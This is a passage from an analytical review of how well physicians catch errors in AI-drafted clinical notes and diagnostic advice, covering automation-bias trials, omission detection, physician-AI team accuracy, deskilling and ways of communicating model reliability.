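A long list of trivial errors can make a careful physician look inattentive, because she has good reason to leave most of them uncorrected, but a very short list omits errors she should have caught. Fox's group asked a physician on its own team to judge nine important suspected errors that the strict check had rejected, and the physician considered all nine genuine.

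Experiments with planted errors avoid part of this problem because researchers decide in advance what the reviewer should find. But they also decide how hard those errors are to spot, and they may plant mistakes unlike the ones a model makes.

A physician's own diagnostic accuracy isn't a good estimate of how often she will catch a model's errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. Suppose a physician working alone and a model each get 90 of 100 cases right. She may catch none of the model's 10 errors if she gets the same cases wrong, but could in principle catch all of them if her own errors are on entirely different cases. The paper also notes that guidance on clinical AI consistently calls for human oversight but rarely specifies how to tell whether it is working.

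### Wrong advice from AI and from other sources

Qazi and colleagues measured the effect of wrong AI advice on physicians' diagnoses in a trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional medical resources. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three vignettes.

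Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant belonged to graded the answers. They considered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports these results:

| | Unaltered advice | Advice with planted errors | Adjusted difference |
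| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The 14-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 points. A single wrong recommendation probably had a larger effect, because both groups received unaltered advice on three of the six vignettes. If the groups did equally well on those, they differed by about 28 points on the other three. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians assigned to flawed advice may never have read it.

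The trial was small, with 44 participants in the results and 50 in its registration, *Trust or Verify?*. All the participants had received AI training, so the trial shows that trained physicians were still vulnerable to automation bias, but it can't show how they would have done without the training. It therefore doesn't support Ashoo's conclusion that the training made no difference. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a possible remedy.

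In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A physician who gets a wrong suggestion from a senior colleague or a textbook may also make a worse diagnosis, but that wouldn't be called automation bias. The trial compared good AI advice with bad AI advice, so it can't separate the effect of wrong advice from the effect of advice coming from a machine.

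To settle the question, researchers would need to give other physicians the same recommendations, including the errors, but attribute them to an experienced colleague. If wrong advice lowered scores by 14 points under both labels, Zwaan and her coauthors would be right. If it lowered them by 14 points with the AI label and only 5 with the human one, the other 9 points would be due to the AI label. Each label would also need a group given correct advice, since physicians might trust correct advice more from one source than the other.

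The X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues had nearly this design. Physicians' diagnoses did not differ significantly by whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a radiologist, which supports the objection. A follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used the same materials but only correct advice. It found that physicians diagnosed more accurately when they thought the advice came from an AI. If they follow AI advice more readily when it is right, they might also do so when it is wrong, but the follow-up could not test that. Neither experiment involved a live conversation with a language model, which may be more persuasive than a short written opinion.

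Qazi's trial also had no group that worked without advice, so part of the 14-point difference could reflect help that the second group didn't get rather than harm from the planted errors. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 111 medical students that included such a group. Misleading AI explanations significantly reduced the students' accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanations. For these students, most of the difference between good and bad advice came from the harm caused by bad advice. Experienced physicians know more and may be harder to mislead.

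The objection affects how hospitals should respond to wrong advice more than how much they should worry about it, because a missed diagnosis harms the patient whether a model or a textbook misled the physician. If physicians are equally vulnerable to wrong information from any source, warning them about AI in particular will achieve little, and the main question is whether the model is wrong more or less often than the sources it replaces.

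### What makes an error hard to see

Readers can't tell whether a sentence is true from how fluent it is. In Fox's audit, two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, but the note still included an examination section describing the patient's rash. The clinician who took that call could easily have recognized the mistake, but to anyone else the entry looked like a normal examination.

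Major errors are also rare enough that reviewers may stop expecting them. At the rate Asgari and colleagues found, a clinician would read more than five notes, or about 155 sentences, for every major hallucination. A clinician who has seen only good drafts for a week will probably read the next one less carefully. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, by contrast, half of the vignettes in one group came with planted errors, and 4 of Biro's 18 drafts were flawed. This difference alone could make detection rates lower in everyday work than in these simulations.

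The rarity of errors also limits how much a better model helps. In the earlier example, a model that made 25 errors instead of 50 would leave 21 after review if reviewers still caught 16%. If reviewers relaxed and caught only 8%, 23 would remain. That is still far fewer than the original 42, so a hospital should prefer the better model, but it should not assume that the detection rate will stay the same.

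Clinicians can usually compare a draft with what they remember of the patient, but participants in a simulation can't because they never met the patient. Memory may partly explain why emergency clinicians caught so many unsupported additions. It is less useful when a physician reviews a reply to a patient they last saw a year ago, or a summary of records that other people wrote.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which predictions from a deliberately biased model reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy to 61.7%, below their accuracy without help. In an accompanying editorial, Rohan Khera of Yale and his coauthors wrote that clinicians' usual time pressures would probably make such errors worse.

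Qazi's participants had an average of 12.5 minutes per vignette, much longer than most clinicians can spend on a draft. In the Korean study, the median time to write a note with the model's help was 32 seconds. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that rate, a physician who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half a day editing notes.

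Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes research that compared AI-generated replies with real ones, using 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians. The researchers concluded that physicians may spend more time editing an AI draft than they would have spent writing the reply themselves. When that happens, a physician has to either accept the lost time or check less.

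### Omissions

*For the record* suggests that omissions may be particularly hard for reviewers to identify, because noticing that a note leaves out a penicillin allergy, for example, requires remembering the allergy or going back to the recording. In three audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in AI-written notes. The share was 23% in their own audit, which used a stricter standard.

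The evidence that people find omissions harder to spot than false statements is weaker than this reasoning suggests. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to their audit, reports that physicians in a planted-error study by Biro's group caught omissions about as often as objective errors. Physicians may notice omissions because they know what a note or reply should contain, or they may be bad at finding both kinds of error.

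Language models clearly have more trouble detecting omissions than added or altered statements. Companies often use a second model to check a scribe's notes. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of such a checker on pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, and counted how often the checker gave the flawed note a lower score. Guessing would succeed half the time. The checkers succeeded 79 to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, and 50 to 63% of the time when it was an omission.

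The checkers improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of the two methods that did this still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of intact notes. A hospital that adds an automatic check before clinician review should not expect it to find most of the omissions. The researchers work for a firm that evaluates AI systems, so they have an interest in the subject, but they have published their test cases.

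Clinicians could use the same method by writing down the important facts before opening the draft. That would probably help them catch omissions, but it would use up much of the time a scribe is supposed to save.

### Redoing the reasoning

Physicians can check a note against a recording, but they have no such source for advice about diagnosis or treatment. Ashoo divides checking this advice into three steps. The physician first checks whether the cited studies exist and contain the claims attributed to them. Then she checks whether the model interpreted the studies correctly, including their limitations and which patients they excluded. Finally, she decides whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and fits her patient.

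The first step may take a minute, but the other two can take as long as researching the question from scratch. Suppose a model recommends a drug and accurately summarizes three real trials that it cites, all of which excluded people with kidney disease. If the patient has kidney disease, the recommendation may be unsafe. A physician who follows the links will find that every citation is correct, and will discover the problem only if she thinks to check who was in the trials.

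Reading the model's explanation is not a reliable way to check its answer. As Ashoo points out, the model generates the explanation too, so it may not describe how the model reached its answer. An answer can also be right while the explanation is wrong, or the other way around. *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025), a study of whether trainee general practitioners could spot ChatGPT's hallucinations, treated these as separate types of error. A physician who checks only the answer may accept a false explanation and apply it to her next patient.

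Ashoo asks how much work AI saves physicians if they have to repeat all the reasoning. That depends on the task. Confirming a diagnosis is often easier than thinking of it, so a model that suggests a rare disease can save a physician hours if one blood test will confirm it. A model that drafts a treatment plan balancing five conditions may save her no time, because she may have to redo the reasoning to check it.

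### Why counting edits doesn't measure safety

Hospitals can easily record how much clinicians change a draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that studies of AI-drafted replies commonly used message length and edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. However, frequent edits don't reliably show that clinicians are reading carefully, nor do rare edits reliably show that the drafts are good.

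In the pediatric trial, clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts (83%), but they left 16 of the 22 wrong abbreviation expansions in place while changing other things. The edit rate alone could therefore make review look more effective than it was.

The number of edits a physician makes doesn't show how many harmful errors the physician catches. Suppose one physician rewrites the greeting and closing of every message but never notices a wrong dose, while another makes only one edit in 50 messages, correcting a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg. The first has a much higher edit count, but only the second has prevented any harm. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* makes a similar criticism of text-similarity scores, which typically describe a whole note without showing what content changed.

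A fall in the number of edits is just as ambiguous, because the hospital's statistics would look the same whether the model had improved or clinicians had started to approve drafts without reading them.

Asking physicians to report errors is better than counting edits because physicians can say what was wrong and how much it mattered. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for omissions, hallucinations and other errors. They also rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. But physicians can't report errors they don't notice, so this method measures only what review catches.

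Counting errors regardless of severity can also mislead a hospital. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of five language models on orthodontic questions, found a sevenfold difference between the hallucination rate and the rate of clinically consequential errors. The models' hallucination rates differed by 27 percentage points, but their rates of consequential errors differed by only 6 points. By analogy, a reviewer who removes many harmless hallucinations may have a high detection rate but do little to help patients.

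Yesil recommends that hospitals compare the model's original drafts with the final records. That comparison shows only edits, because an error that nobody caught appears in both versions. An auditor also needs something to check the record against, such as the recording of the visit, the laboratory results or a second clinician's independent reading. Waiting for missed errors to harm patients would be a slow and unreliable way to find them, particularly since the physicians in Vinas's experiments learned little from seeing what happened to their patients.

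To estimate clinicians' detection rate to within about 10 percentage points, even a good audit needs close to 100 known errors. If 5% of outputs are wrong, auditors would have to check about 2,000 to find that many. Planting errors in drafts would be quicker, but the hospital would then need a reliable way to remove the missed ones before the drafts reached patients' records.

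## Whether physician and AI together outperform either alone

A physician's review improves on the model only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. To do that, she must be right in enough of the cases where the model is wrong, and she must know when to override it.

### When a physician adds value

Suppose a physician and a model separately judge whether each of 100 patients has a disease. These numbers are invented:

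| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physician right | 68 | 7 | 75 |
| Physician wrong | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

When they agree, the physician has no reason to change her answer. The result therefore depends on the 27 patients they disagree about. If she makes the final decision,

correct diagnoses = 88 + C − S,

where C is the number of model errors she corrects and S is the number of correct model answers she replaces with her own wrong ones.

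| How the physician handles disagreements | C (at most 7) | S (at most 20) | Correct diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always follows the model | 0 | 0 | 88 |
| Always keeps her own answer | 7 | 20 | 75 |
| Overrides too freely | 5 | 8 | 85 |
| Overrides selectively | 6 | 3 | 91 |

The physician in the third row does much better with the model than she would alone, but the model alone would have diagnosed three more patients correctly.

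Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, use "synergy" to mean that a team is more accurate than either member. If the team always keeps an answer that both members gave, synergy requires that C be larger than S and that the physician adopt more correct answers than wrong ones when she switches to the model's.

Real physicians can easily fail the first test. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians rejected wrong advice and accepted correct advice a little under two-thirds of the time. At those rates, the hypothetical team would get about 85 cases right, three fewer than the model alone.

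A better model leaves less room for bad overrides. If the model were right in 95 of 100 cases and the physician in 75, she might be able to correct only two of its five errors. There would then be 22 cases that only the model got right, and she could wrongly override it in at most one of them and still be more accurate than the model alone. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found a related "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the algorithm discouraged people from correcting it. They also found that teams could achieve synergy despite automation bias, provided the human's and the algorithm's errors were sufficiently unrelated.

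Campagner and colleagues cite a proof by Peng and colleagues that a rule for combining the physician's and the model's judgments can't generally outperform both if it uses only their overall accuracies. The physician also needs information about the particular case, such as a physical sign that the model wasn't given.

### The GPT-4 trials

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran the best-known trial of a physician-AI team, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). They gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes. All of them could use conventional resources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which physicians had access to GPT-4 scored each physician's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

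Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After statistical adjustment, physicians with GPT-4 were about 2 points ahead, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 4 points behind to 8 points ahead. The trial therefore ruled out a large average benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

The model's lead is less certain than it appears. It comes from three runs on six cases, and the confidence interval for its 16-point advantage over unaided physicians is 2 to 30 points. The researchers had also carefully developed the prompt for the model-only runs. Physicians may have gained so little because of poor prompts, attachment to a first impression or dismissal of correct suggestions, but the trial tested none of these explanations, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out.

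GPT-4 helped physicians more in a trial where they decided what to do next for a patient. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* randomized 92 physicians and gave them five cases. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, access to GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 41%, almost the same as GPT-4 alone (42%).

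In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield said the similar scores suggest physicians may defer to AI without noticing. But similar averages don't show that physicians gave the model's answers, because they could have rejected some of its good ideas and added about as many of their own. Researchers would need to compare the answers case by case.

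A later OpenAI model, o1-preview, scored 89% on the same five cases, but the grading may have favored it. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd notes that the scoring adds up points across 22 items and deducts nothing for excessive or wrong tests. A model that lists every plausible test would do well, but a physician who ordered them all would waste money and might harm the patient.

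### A system built for collaboration

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues, several of them Goh's coauthors, tested whether a different way of working with GPT-4 would help. They used the same vignettes and scoring as Goh's trial and gave GPT-4 detailed instructions without changing the model itself. The physician and the model each analyzed the case, and the model then produced a table showing where they agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis. The physician could question the model before submitting a final answer.

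The trial analyzed 70 physicians, 39 of them residents. In one group, physicians saw the model's analysis before giving their own. In the other, they answered first with conventional resources, then saw the model's analysis and could revise their answers.

| | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians, AI opinion second | 82% |
| Physicians, AI opinion first | 85% |
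| AI alone | 87% |

Both ways of using AI improved on conventional resources, but neither beat the model. The model's lead over the teams was not statistically significant, and its score came from only 30 responses. (Its median was 89.5%, which explains the 90% in the paper's summary.)

Seeing the AI's opinion first made no significant difference to physicians' overall scores, but those who did scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. The confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 16 points, so the advantage could be small. The trial also didn't test what happens when the model is badly wrong, which is when an early AI opinion is most dangerous.

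The trial had no separate group working without AI, so the 75% comes from the first answers of physicians who later saw the AI's opinion. Some of their improvement could therefore come from looking at the case a second time rather than from the AI. When they revised their answers, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The trial can't show which part of the new system helped. Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design, because unmodified GPT-4 had made little difference in Goh's trial. But a facilitator also showed every participant how to paste the whole vignette into the model, and these physicians had more experience with language models than those in Goh's trial. Perhaps physicians who pasted the whole vignette into unmodified GPT-4 would have done just as well.

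Asking for the AI's opinion second also caused a problem. Physicians pasted in their own answers along with the case, and the model tended to repeat them despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's analysis 48% of the time when its input included them, compared with 3% when it didn't. Such repetition keeps the model from correcting the physician's mistakes. Giving the model only the vignette at first, and the physician's answers later, should avoid this.

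### Emergency cases at a Boston hospital

Newer models have done better on their own. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 with two attending physicians on 76 emergency department cases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and the physicians each read the same text from the patient's record at three points and listed possible diagnoses. Two other physicians, who could rarely tell which lists came from a model, graded a list as correct if it contained the true diagnosis or something very close to it.

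| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the record contained the least information. o1 dates from December 2024, and Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to do at least as well.

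Brodeur and colleagues caution that many medical benchmarks, "including several studied here", depend on clinicians to select and tidy the cases. They were describing benchmarks in general, not the emergency records specifically. Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, told Michigan Public that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department" (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026).

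The emergency records were messy, but clinicians had written them. In the study's earlier version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) report that nurses recorded the triage text, contrary to Sivanathan and colleagues, who say physicians did. That text included a presumptive diagnosis, and by admission the record also contained the treating doctors' assessment and plan. The comparison was fair, since the two physicians read the same text, but the model depended on people who had questioned and examined the patient. The two physicians were internists, not emergency specialists, and all the patients were sick enough to be admitted.

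The study didn't test physicians working with the model, and we can't infer from its averages how well they would do together. At triage, o1 was right in 51 of the 76 cases and the first physician in 42. A team that chose the correct answer whenever either had it would reach 67% if the physician was right only where the model was, and 100% if she was right in all 25 cases the model got wrong. Xing also criticized the study for not analyzing where the model failed, such as among older patients or those with unusual symptoms. A hospital would need that analysis to know whether its physicians could correct the model.

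### Pooled results

Meta-analyses mostly find that people perform better with AI than without it, but that the combination performs worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on generative AI in many fields, not only medicine. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (Hedges' g), enough to move an average performer to about the 70th percentile of those without AI. But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations.

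The same researchers had found a similar pattern in 2024, when most of the studies involved older kinds of AI.

| Meta-analysis | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024: 106 experiments | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026: 420 papers | +0.53 | −0.35 |

AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples. The comparison between teams and the better of the person or the AI working alone uses 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. This comparison is also slightly biased against teams. If a person and an AI are equally good, one will still score higher by chance in any given experiment, and the team is compared with that higher score.

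For physicians using language models, the average benefit is smaller. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel) compares physicians with and without a model and reports a g of 0.20 across 15 studies with 498 physicians, which would move an average physician to about the 58th percentile. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians with a model did not consistently outperform the model alone, though they considered the evidence highly uncertain.

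*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that in the 2024 results, people and AI working together beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

A habit of favoring one's own opinion could produce both results. Suppose people keep their correct answers 90% of the time when the AI is wrong, but accept its corrections only half the time. In the invented example, the team would get about 84 cases right, compared with 88 for the model alone. If the accuracies were swapped, with the physician right in 88 cases and the model in 75, the team would get between 89 and 90 right. The habit does little harm when the person's opinion is usually the better one. An epocrates summary reports that people making expert decisions are especially prone to reject an algorithm's advice.

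These results may understate what teams can achieve with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most gave participants little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Teams did somewhat better in studies that told participants whether their decisions had been right, but the evidence was tentative.

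### A physician on every decision

There are three main views on how to combine physicians and models. The most cautious is that a physician should decide every case. Goh and colleagues warned against reading their results as support for using models to diagnose without physician oversight, because clinicians had prepared the vignettes and the trial didn't test interviewing a patient. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey told the Science Media Centre that AI should support medical reasoning only within clinical systems that have human oversight, safeguards and accountability.

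The best argument that physician and AI together outperform either alone is that physicians know things the model doesn't. In the trials by Goh and Everett, the physician and the model worked from the same written case. A physician at the bedside may see that a patient is gray and sweating, or hear from his daughter that he stopped taking his pills. That information could help her correct the model, but the trials left it out, so they probably underestimate what a physician can add.

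However, Medical Economics describes an argument that once AI alone is reliably better than physicians at a task, adding a physician tends to make results worse. It cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. A physician who has information the model lacks also doesn't need the final say, since she could give that information to the model. That would work for a fact she can put into words, but perhaps not for a general impression that a patient is getting worse.

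### Dividing the cases

A second view is that physicians and models should each work alone on the cases they handle better. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol made this argument for radiology in *Beyond Assistance* (2025). Everett and colleagues cite Wilder and colleagues, who had trained an algorithm to concentrate on cancer slides that pathologists found difficult and to pass others to a pathologist. Vaccaro's 2026 analysis also found that teams performed better when people and AI did different parts of a task, although the studies differed in many other ways.

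Division could raise accuracy without requiring anyone to judge when to override the model. Suppose 80 of the 100 invented cases are routine and 20 are unusual:

| | Routine (80) | Unusual (20) | Total correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physician alone | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Model alone | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| Model on routine, physician on unusual | 76 | 15 | 91 |

This matches the physician who overrides selectively, and the physician only has to see 20 patients. But someone has to sort the cases before anyone knows the diagnosis, and a headache can look routine because the patient didn't mention that it began within seconds. If the hospital sent 80 random patients to the model and the other 20 to the physician, they would get only about 85 right.

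A model's confidence could help decide which cases to send to it. In the primary care study discussed by Sivanathan and colleagues, a confidence filter removed 82.1% of the diagnoses that reviewers later judged unrelated to the true one. But that study included only patients with a single, fairly clear problem. Sorting cases may be much harder in an emergency department, where a confident mistake can be fatal and no physician would be checking the cases sent to the model.

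### AI as a second reader

In the third option, the physician decides first and the model gives a second opinion. Ewen Harrison of the University of Edinburgh told the Science Media Centre that hospitals should test models in this role and monitor whether patients get better, safer and quicker care. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London thought a second opinion at triage could be valuable, but only after trials in real patients show a benefit.

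A second reader is useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) found that combining the diagnoses of physicians and language models gave the most accurate results. A formula combines the separate answers, so no physician has to decide whether to accept the model's advice.

The hospital still has to choose what to do when the readers disagree. Campagner and colleagues describe two simple rules: treat the patient as having the disease if either reader thinks so, or only if both do. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and each reader has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If their errors are unrelated, the results would be:

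| Rule | Patients missed | False alarms | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reader | 40 | 80 | 880 |
| Either reader is enough | 8 | 152 | 840 |
| Both readers must agree | 72 | 8 | 920 |

The most accurate rule misses the most patients. To detect heart attacks, a hospital would probably prefer the least accurate rule and accept the extra tests. In practice, many of the same cases are difficult for both physicians and models, so a second reader would catch fewer of the missed patients than the table suggests.

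Hospitals usually let the physician settle disagreements instead of using a fixed rule, so bad overrides remain possible. In Everett's trial, the second opinion improved the most important part of the answer about four times as often as it worsened it. That is encouraging, but a safety assessment would also have to consider how serious the errors were in the 12 cases that got worse. Second reading seems the easiest option to try now, because the physician still examines every patient. Dividing cases between physician and AI could save more time, but hospitals would first need evidence that they can sort them safely.

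### Loss of skill

All three arrangements depend on physicians being able to diagnose well without the model. If they lose that ability through lack of practice, they will correct fewer of the model's errors.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centers in Poland that introduced software for spotting polyps. They looked only at procedures done without the software, from the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the physician finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

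The share of procedures in which physicians found an adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were otherwise alike, physicians would have missed adenomas in about 60 more of every 1,000 people.

The study was observational, so it can't prove that the software caused the decline. The researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign some physicians to keep working without AI. The centers also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, and busier physicians may have searched less carefully. Even if the software was responsible, three months seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. Physicians may instead have become less attentive when the software was off, which might be easier to reverse.

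A stronger study would randomly assign physicians to work with or without the software for several months, then test everyone without it for long enough to see whether performance recovers. Polyp detection is a visual task, so researchers would have to study diagnostic reasoning with language models separately.

The physicians in the Polish study were experienced, which gives reason to question the AMA survey's finding that few physicians worry about their own skills. Even a small loss of skill could matter a great deal to a team. In the first invented example, the selective physician corrected six of the seven model errors she could recognize and spoiled three correct answers, for a total of 91. If she could recognize only four errors and corrected three of them, the total would fall to 88, the same as the model alone.

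## Information and training meant to correct over-reliance and under-reliance

Even a physician who has kept her skills needs to know which of a model's recommendations to override. Hospitals and developers can try to help by telling her how accurate the model is, warning her about doubtful answers, showing her the reasons for its answers, or teaching her its weaknesses.

To work, information or training must lead a physician to follow more of a model's correct recommendations without following more of its wrong ones, or fewer wrong ones without following fewer correct ones. Suppose a model disagrees with her first answer in 30 cases, and the model is right in 20 of them and she is right in the other 10. Ideally, she would switch to the model's answer in those 20 cases and keep her own in the other 10.

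| How often she accepts the model's answer | Right in the model's 20 | Right in her 10 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half the time | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 80% of the time, whoever is right | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| 80% when it is right, 20% when it is wrong | 16 | 8 | 24 |

In the second row, a more persuasive display raises her total by three, but she now gives up eight of her ten correct answers. If a study reported only the total, this display would look like a success.

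### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

The simplest remedy is to tell clinicians how often the model is right. In Huang's experiment, a third of the Danish physicians largely ignored the AI tool even though they knew its sensitivity and specificity.

In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Wang and four coauthors (2026) argue that physicians need more specific information, namely how well the system did on earlier cases like the current one. Their evidence is a study of 272 people that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) describes the original experiment. The participants were US adults recruited online, not clinicians, and they predicted whether people in California earned more or less than $80,000 a year. The researchers chose this task partly because it requires no expert knowledge.

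Each participant judged 40 people from facts such as age, education and type of work. The AI was right about 32 of the 40. One group worked without the AI, and a second saw only its predictions. A third also learned that the AI was right 80% of the time. A fourth saw the AI's confidence in each prediction, and a fifth saw how often it had been right about similar people. The researchers produced that last figure by training a second model on the first one's mistakes and using it to sort people into groups.

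The table gives each group's average score. Its other columns show the odds that participants followed the AI, compared with participants who saw only its predictions.

| Information shown | Average score | AI right | AI wrong, figure low | AI wrong, figure high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 78.0% | | | |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
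| Confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Information about the model's overall accuracy made no significant difference to scores. But with only about 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a benefit of nearly five points, so Wang's summary that this information "did not improve decisions at all" is too strong.

The argument for showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases is also weaker than Wang and coauthors suggest. Showing the AI's confidence, which many systems can already do, worked at least as well. Scores were significantly higher with either display than without AI, but the researchers recruited the group without AI separately and did not randomly assign people to it. Scores were 2.5 points higher with similar-case accuracy than with the prediction alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

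Wang's article also describes similar-case accuracy as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. In the original results, however, participants were more likely to follow the AI in those cases when they saw similar-case accuracy than when they saw only the prediction. The increase was smaller than with the confidence display, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Participants seem to have sensibly relied on the figures. Behzad and colleagues had chosen the AI's eight wrong predictions so that four had suitably low figures and four had misleadingly high ones. Participants caught more of the errors with low figures and fewer of those with high figures. The benefit to a hospital would therefore depend on how often the system's wrong answers come with a low figure.

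A hospital could calculate similar-case accuracy for a sepsis alarm because it knows what happened to earlier patients. This would be much harder for a language model that answers open-ended questions, because someone would have to decide which earlier questions were similar and whether each answer was right. Even in the income task, the second model predicted the first model's mistakes with only 66% accuracy.

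### Labels and model cards

A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model's intended use, training data, test results and known limitations. A product label gives similar information in a more standard form, like the leaflet that comes with a drug. Both could include much of what clinicians ask for, such as a tool's limitations.

Clinicians may want this information and still not use it. None of the experiments on reliance described here gave clinicians a model card, so they don't directly show whether clinicians read the cards or make better decisions with them. A physician with a patient waiting is unlikely to open a separate document, whatever the law requires developers to disclose. If she does, most of its contents will be the same for every patient, like the overall accuracy figure that made little difference in the income experiment.

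A card could be more useful if the software showed the relevant part when the physician needed it. Suppose the card states that a tool detects 90% of heart attacks overall but only 70% in patients over 80. A physician treating an 84-year-old needs to see the second number next to the result. For now, cards probably matter most to the people who choose a hospital's tools, because these people have time to read the cards and many clinicians rely on them to do so.

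### Warnings about individual recommendations

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (medRxiv, June 2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a warning about individual recommendations. They gave 72 physicians six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. All the physicians had already received AI training, as in the group's earlier trial.

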